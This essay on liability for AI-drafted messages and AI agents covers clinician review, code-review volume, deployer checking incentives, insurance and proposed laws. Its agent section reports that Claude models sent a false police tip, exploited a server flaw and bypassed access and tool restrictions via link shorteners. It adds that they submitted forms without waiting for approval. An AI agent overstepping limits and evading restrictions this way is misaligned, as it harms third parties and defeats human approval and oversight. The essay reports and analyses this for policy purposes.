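A clinician who rejects most drafts may just dislike their style, so her rejection rate is weak evidence of how carefully she reads the ones she uses. Edits don't prove that she checked the facts either, since she may have shortened a greeting and left a wrong dose in place. Sending a draft untouched can also be the right decision. In a study of GPT-4 drafts at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, doctors judged 58% of the drafts fit to send without editing and 7% unsafe if left unedited.

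These trials also involved early systems and clinicians who were often trying them for the first time. A doctor who has seen 500 good drafts in a row may read the next one differently.

A wrong AI suggestion can mislead reviewers even when they examine the material themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong, an unrealistically high error rate for a system in use. The most experienced radiologists classified 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

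Review is much more effective when the reviewer already knows what the text should say. *For the record*, a review of research on software that writes up medical appointments, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Someone checking a transcript can compare it with what the speaker said. Omissions were harder to catch because they leave no visible error in the text.

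In the publisher's model, review removes three-quarters of the expected liability. If it removed only 45%, the share that the most experienced radiologists caught, a €60 review would save the publisher €18 instead of €30. The label and the expected fine would then each have to cost more than €42 to make review worthwhile, and the review would protect readers less.

Proper review may also take longer than it first appears. Researchers at Dartmouth analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors, and compared AI drafts with real replies. Doctors might spend longer editing the drafts than writing the replies themselves, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that software at a New York health system also gave staff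 more to read, because it drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that never received a response. If careful review takes longer than writing the reply, conscientious doctors will stop using the drafts, and those who continue may disproportionately be the ones who review them quickly.

Hospitals can check whether review is real more easily than most organizations because their record systems log what staff do. The New York researchers used these logs to study 75 health professionals. A hospital could compare each draft with the message that was sent, and look for long replies that someone approved within three seconds of opening them. It could also plant an occasional error in a draft, see whether the reviewer noticed it, and stop the message before it reached the patient. Each check would make a hospital more likely to catch sham reviews, at little cost, but AB 3030 requires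 none of them.

The logs would miss some AI messages. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* notes that health workers can open a chatbot in a browser without any formal decision by their employer. If a nurse pastes a chatbot's answer into a message, the hospital may have no record that AI wrote it, and so no way to know that it needed a review or a label.

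## What changes when AI agents act instead of producing text?

A clinician who reads an AI draft can stop it before it reaches the patient. There may be no such chance with an AI agent, a system that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as filling in forms, ordering goods or changing computer code. Agents make checking harder. They can harm third parties who never accepted any terms, and they often act without a step like publication, when an editor could review the result. They can also take more actions than people have time to check, and some of those actions are irreversible.

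### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website in Philadelphia. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's job was to think up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page had a form for tips, and the model filled it in, indicating that it might have information about a case.

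CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that the police didn't know about the tip until 81 days later, when Anthropic told them on October 7. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them.

No disclaimer in Anthropic's terms could bind the police. But if the tip had got through and wasted a week of a detective's time, the police might never have learned where it came from. When victims cannot identify a company, its responsibility share is close to zero, even if it disclaims nothing. The check that worked in this case was at the receiving end, where the police website marked the tip as spam.

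Anthropic itself disclosed the false tip. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. Outsiders cannot easily check that judgment because Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request.

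In another case, Fortune reports, the model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. Stopping would have let a person check the forms first, as an editor checks an article before publication. Anthropic describes most of the behaviours as "persistence", by which it means that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. A rule that a person must approve the last step protects third parties only if the agent reliably waits for approval.

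Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). A company that cannot check everything an agent does can still limit what the agent is able to do, and making the company responsible may matter more because it encourages these limits than because it encourages checking. These cases all come from tests and Anthropic's own use, so they do not show how often customers' agents do similar things.

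### More work than reviewers can check

The best evidence on volume comes from programming, where companies record each change and who reviewed it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed.

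The company reached its goal after ten months. By then, the total number of proposed changes had risen to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times its level. The table shows how review changed.

| Share of proposed changes that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
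| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

People still did more reviewing in total than before. The number of changes rose 3.1 times while the share with a written comment fell from 39% to 21%, so the number with a written comment rose about 1.7 times, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout. The company therefore increased the amount of careful review only by adding people, and the rest of the extra changes were approved without comment or left to AI. The number of changes that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

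This does not seem to have caused a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects. Reviewers may have dropped mainly the least useful checks, or the damage may take longer to appear. The study also did not test the effect of disclaimers, since the company did not become less responsible for its software during that time. It shows that review can become less thorough simply because there is more to review.

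Code changes by people who run many agents at once seem to get even less review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI. For people operating fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%, but their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use.

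AI agents can generate far more records than people can review. After Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for similar incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a first scan flagged 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed. A person reading one flagged record a minute would have needed about 77 years of full-time work. The search found no further incidents as serious as the four Anthropic already knew about. An earlier search of about 141,000 records had missed one of those four because it overlooked some tests that had internet access.

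### A thousand actions a day

When a deployer has too much to check, its share of the responsibility affects what it leaves unchecked. Suppose a company's agent places 980 routine orders and makes 20 large payments a day. A wrong order costs someone $200, and a wrong payment costs someone $5,000. The agent gets 1% of each kind wrong. A check costs $1 and finds 80% of errors.

Checking a routine order avoids an expected loss of $1.60, and checking a large payment avoids $40, so a deployer that bears the whole loss will check both. If it bears only half, checking a routine order saves it 80 cents, which is less than the check costs. It will stop checking routine orders but keep checking large payments, where each check still saves it $20.

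| What the deployer checks | Daily cost of checking | Expected daily loss from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $2,960 | $2,960 |
| Only the 20 large payments | $20 | $2,160 | $2,180 |
| Everything | $1,000 | $592 | $1,592 |

With a share of one half, the deployer saves $196 a day by checking only the large payments, while other people lose an extra $784 a day.

The deployer stops checking routine orders when its share falls below 62.5%, but it keeps checking large payments until its share falls below 2.5%. A disclaimer is therefore unlikely to end the checks on large payments, which individually matter most. The harm comes from small errors, which are harder to correct in court. In this example, about eight more people a day each lose $200, and few of them will sue over that amount. If they don't, the deployer's share for routine orders falls even further.

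Reviewers' time is limited even when the deployer is fully responsible. If each check takes a minute, checking all 1,000 actions takes nearly 17 hours a day, which is the work of about two full-time employees. Suppose the agent's work triples and the number of reviewers grows by half, much as happened at the software company. The reviewers can then check 1,500 of the 3,000 actions. A fully responsible deployer would have them check all 60 large payments and about half of the routine orders. It would also have a reason to hire more reviewers or slow the agent down, while a deployer with a half share of the responsibility would not.

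The value of a check also depends on when it happens. If the company can cancel a wrong order the next morning at no cost, checking then is as good as checking beforehand. If cancelling recovers only half of the $200, the late check saves 80 cents, and even a fully responsible deployer will skip it. Once an agent has sent someone's medical records to a stranger, a check cannot undo the disclosure, although it may help prevent the next error. Irreversible actions therefore need a check in advance, which makes the agent slower and less useful.

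### Who answers for what an agent does

Terms like Anthropic's and Instacart's treat an agent's actions the same way as a chatbot's answers. The user has to supervise the agent and bear the loss if it goes wrong.

Such terms cannot take away a stranger's right to sue, but they can affect who eventually pays. If Claude damaged someone's website while working for a user, the owner might sue Anthropic, which could then ask the user to cover the cost under its terms. That would give the user a reason to supervise Claude, but the arrangement would work poorly if the loss were $500,000 and the user had only $2,000.

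The law usually attributes an agent's contracts to the person or company using it. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which computer programs can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. A company whose agent orders 500 chairs instead of 50 cannot get out of the contract simply because nobody approved the order. But a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's automated system may be able to cancel if the system gave her no chance to correct the mistake. This gives sellers a reason to add a confirmation step.

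A deployer may have to honour a transaction even when reversing it would be technically easy. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led automated programs to trade at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, and Singapore's Court of Appeal held that this breached its contract. To decide whether one side had exploited a mistake, the majority asked what the programmer had known when he wrote the program. That approach suits a program that follows fixed rules, but it is less helpful for an AI agent that chooses how to do a task nobody planned in detail.

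A deployer is usually liable for harm to strangers only if it was careless, for example by giving the agent access to systems it did not need. California bars deployers from using the AI's autonomy as a defense, and the EU's strict product liability covers some injuries and damage to property. Strangers may still bear the loss when checking is expensive. If a check on a routine order cost $2 instead of $1, it would cost more than the $1.60 of loss it avoids, and a court might well find that skipping it was reasonable. Strangers would then bear an expected loss of $2 on every order, unless the deployer were strictly liable.

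The EU's review-or-label rule covers little of what agents do, because under the Commission's guidelines it applies only to published text on matters of public interest. The rule would apply if an agent posted an unreviewed article about a medicine on a company's website, but not if it ordered the wrong medicine, deleted a file or sent a false tip to one police department.

### Proposals in Congress

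The SAFE AI Act would deal more directly with harm to third parties. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on November 19, followed by a discussion draft. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes rules requiring companies that develop the most advanced models to have safety frameworks and report incidents, with civil penalties for violations. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

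Incident reporting could matter as much as liability, because a victim who doesn't know whose agent caused the harm cannot make a claim. The Philadelphia police learned about the false tip only because Anthropic told them.

As with the AI LEAD Act, making developers liable would give them more reason to build safer agents but could give deployers less reason to check those agents. A liable developer might require its customers to supervise their agents, or use its terms to recover the damages from customers. Legislators would have to decide whether to let developers recover damages this way, since it could undo much of their liability.

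People would also dispute what counts as "unintended". If a user asks an agent to collect some prices and it breaks into a competitor's server to get them, the user presumably did not intend the break-in. Her intent is less clear if she told the agent to get the prices by any means necessary. A developer would want a record of her instructions, which would at least make carelessness easier to prove.

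Other proposals divide responsibility differently. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push by several senators to make both the makers and the users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable for misuse of the models. Holding both groups liable makes sense where each can prevent part of the harm.

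### Why companies might deploy agents they cannot check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that companies will tend to check agents too little. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls much less, because verification depends on people's time and experience and on how long it takes to see whether something worked. So the range of tasks agents can do cheaply grows faster than the range people can afford to check.

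People mostly used early AI products for things they could judge in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. Agents take on longer tasks with higher stakes, many of which are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Catalini and colleagues call this combination the "Runaway Risk Zone".

Competition may push companies into this zone because they keep the savings while others bear much of the risk. Suppose an agent saves the company $1.20 in labour on each routine order in the earlier example. Errors cost an average of $2 per order without a check, and errors and checking together cost $1.40 with one. Either way the agent costs more than it saves, so a company that bore the full loss would not use it for these orders. A company that bears half the loss pays only $1 for errors if it doesn't check, so it gains 20 cents per order by using the agent, while society as a whole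 loses 80 cents.

In this case, telling the company to check would be the wrong advice, because it would be better not to use the agent at all. A rule based only on whether someone reviewed each action would not account for this.

Catalini and colleagues also expect a shortage of people who can check agents' work. Junior employees learn to recognise mistakes by doing routine work, and agents are taking over that work. Experts are recording what they know in forms that help train their replacements. These are predictions from a theoretical model. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the number of reviewers was still growing, though more slowly than the amount of work.

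Companies can also use AI to check AI. Suppose an automated check costs five cents and finds half of the errors in routine orders. The combined cost of errors and checking falls to $1.05 per order, compared with $1.40 for human checks, and even a deployer that bears only half the loss will use it. But Catalini and colleagues warn that two AI systems may have the same blind spots. If the checker finds only one error in ten, the combined cost is $1.85, and the deployer may still believe it is $1.05. A human check of a small random sample would reveal the difference.

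The paper's proposals include laws that make companies bear rare but very large losses, and public investment in the tools and data that verification requires. It also predicts that companies will compete by guaranteeing the results of their agents' work, which it calls "Liability-as-a-Service". For example, a customer would pay for a correctly processed invoice, and the seller would pay if the agent got it wrong. Such a guarantee is the opposite of a disclaimer and gives the seller a strong reason to check the agent's work. But like a full warranty, it leaves the customer with less reason to check, and it protects the customer only as far as the seller can pay.

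### Insurers that exclude AI

Insurance could make such a guarantee credible, but some insurers are withdrawing cover for AI. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) reports that general liability policies began to exclude generative AI in January 2026. Around the same time, other insurers started offering specialised AI cover, with limits in the tens of millions of dollars per organisation.

An insurance exclusion gives a wealthy deployer more reason to check an agent's work, since it can no longer leave the loss to its insurer. It may not be enough to make a deployer with few assets check, because that deployer can't lose more than it owns. Suppose an agent has a one in 1,000 chance of destroying $1 million worth of a stranger's data. A specialist's check costs $500 and would catch four in five such errors, so it avoids an expected loss of $800. A company with $5 million in assets that must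 pay for any harm will make the check. A company with $500,000 can lose only half of the $1 million, so the check saves it an expected $400, which is less than the fee, and it will skip the check. It would need at least $625,000 in assets for the check to be worth the fee.

An insurer could have required the smaller company to check as a condition of coverage. If the insurer excludes AI instead, nobody imposes that requirement, and the stranger recovers at most half of the loss. Insurance without conditions would pay the stranger the full $1 million, but it would encourage checking no more than the exclusion does, because the company would have no financial reason to spend $500 on preventing the loss.

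Bauer, who works for a compliance firm, models professional practices that use AI and promise to pay a fixed sum if they fail to catch an AI error. Practices whose staff are good at catching errors expect to pay less often, so they can afford to promise larger sums, and clients can use the sum to tell good practices from bad ones. Insurance makes the sum a less reliable signal if the insurer charges both kinds of practice the same premium.

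In Bauer's model, a promise distinguishes good practices over a range of jobs that depends on the practice's own capital plus the part of the insurer's capital backed by audits. Suppose the practice has $1 million, the insurer has $10 million and the insurer adds no markup. If the insurer never audits the practice, this range corresponds to only $1 million of capital. If its audits reveal the truth half the time, the figure rises to $6 million, and with perfect audits it rises to $11 million.

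The model concerns human skill in professional firms, so applying it to agents is an inference. It suggests that a law requiring deployers to buy insurance would do little to improve checking unless insurers also inspected how deployers supervise their agents. Such a law could still help victims get compensated.

### Adapting the review-or-label rule

Letting a deployer label an agent's action instead of reviewing it makes sense only if the people who see the label can protect themselves. The Philadelphia police could have set aside a tip labelled as an AI agent's work, but a label doesn't help someone whose files an agent has already deleted.

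Labels on actions could have more effect than labels on text, because the recipient can refuse to deal with the agent. Suppose a hotel rejects one in 50 labelled bookings, and each booking is worth $60 to the deployer. The label costs the deployer an average of $1.20 per booking, which is more than the $1 it costs to check one. The deployer will therefore prefer to review each booking, or to fake the review if nobody is likely to find out.

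The rule could be adapted to set different requirements for different kinds of action, with the deployer responsible for the harm in every case. The requirements in this table are inferred from the arithmetic above, not taken from any of the bills or papers.

| Kind of action | Example | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Costly or irreversible | Paying a large invoice, deleting records | A person approves it in advance |
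| Small and reversible | Making a booking that the hotel can cancel free of charge | A label naming the deployer, plus random checks |
| Small but hard to reverse | Submitting a form to a public body | Advance approval, unless the recipient accepts labelled forms from agents |

A label on an agent's action would have to name the deployer, because "AI" alone would not tell a victim whom to hold responsible. Under the EU rule, naming who is responsible is one condition for a publisher to drop the label. For agents, requiring the name whether or not anyone had reviewed the action would be more useful.

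Approval would also have to cover the final action, not just the plan. A publisher in the EU loses its exemption if AI makes a substantive change after the editor signs off. An agent would be doing the equivalent if it changed the payee after someone had approved the payment. Agents often revise their plans as they go, so what an agent does might be quite different from the plan a person approved. But the more often the agent has to ask for approval, the more likely the person is to approve without looking.

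Checking a random sample of routine actions takes less work than checking them all, but it is more useful for detecting a rise in the error rate than for preventing individual errors. If the agent got 1% of orders wrong and the deployer checked 98 of the 980 routine orders each day, it would find less than one error a day, so the checks would prevent little harm by themselves. Over 30 days it would find about 24 errors at that rate, and about 71 if the rate had risen to 3%. That difference is large enough to show that the error rate has risen and that the deployer should restrict the agent or check more orders.

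An outside auditor could use sampling to raise the deployer's share of the loss. Suppose the auditor examines one action in ten and finds 80% of the errors in that sample, or 8% of all errors. Charging the deployer $2,500 for each routine error found would cost it an average of $200 per error, which is the full harm. The deployer would then have a reason to check routine orders even if no victim ever complained. This is also an inference, and the audit would require complete records of the agent's actions, which the deployer could not delete or edit to escape the charge.

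Large charges do not deter a deployer that cannot pay them. This is the argument for requiring a bond, a sum the deployer sets aside in advance for people its agent harms. A bond stops the deployer from spending that money before a victim makes a claim, but it does not give the deployer more money. In the example of the destroyed data, a bond of $625,000 would be just enough to make the $500 check worthwhile. The company with $500,000 could not provide it alone. It would have to find a guarantor willing to vouch for how it supervises its agent, or leave the work to a company with more assets.
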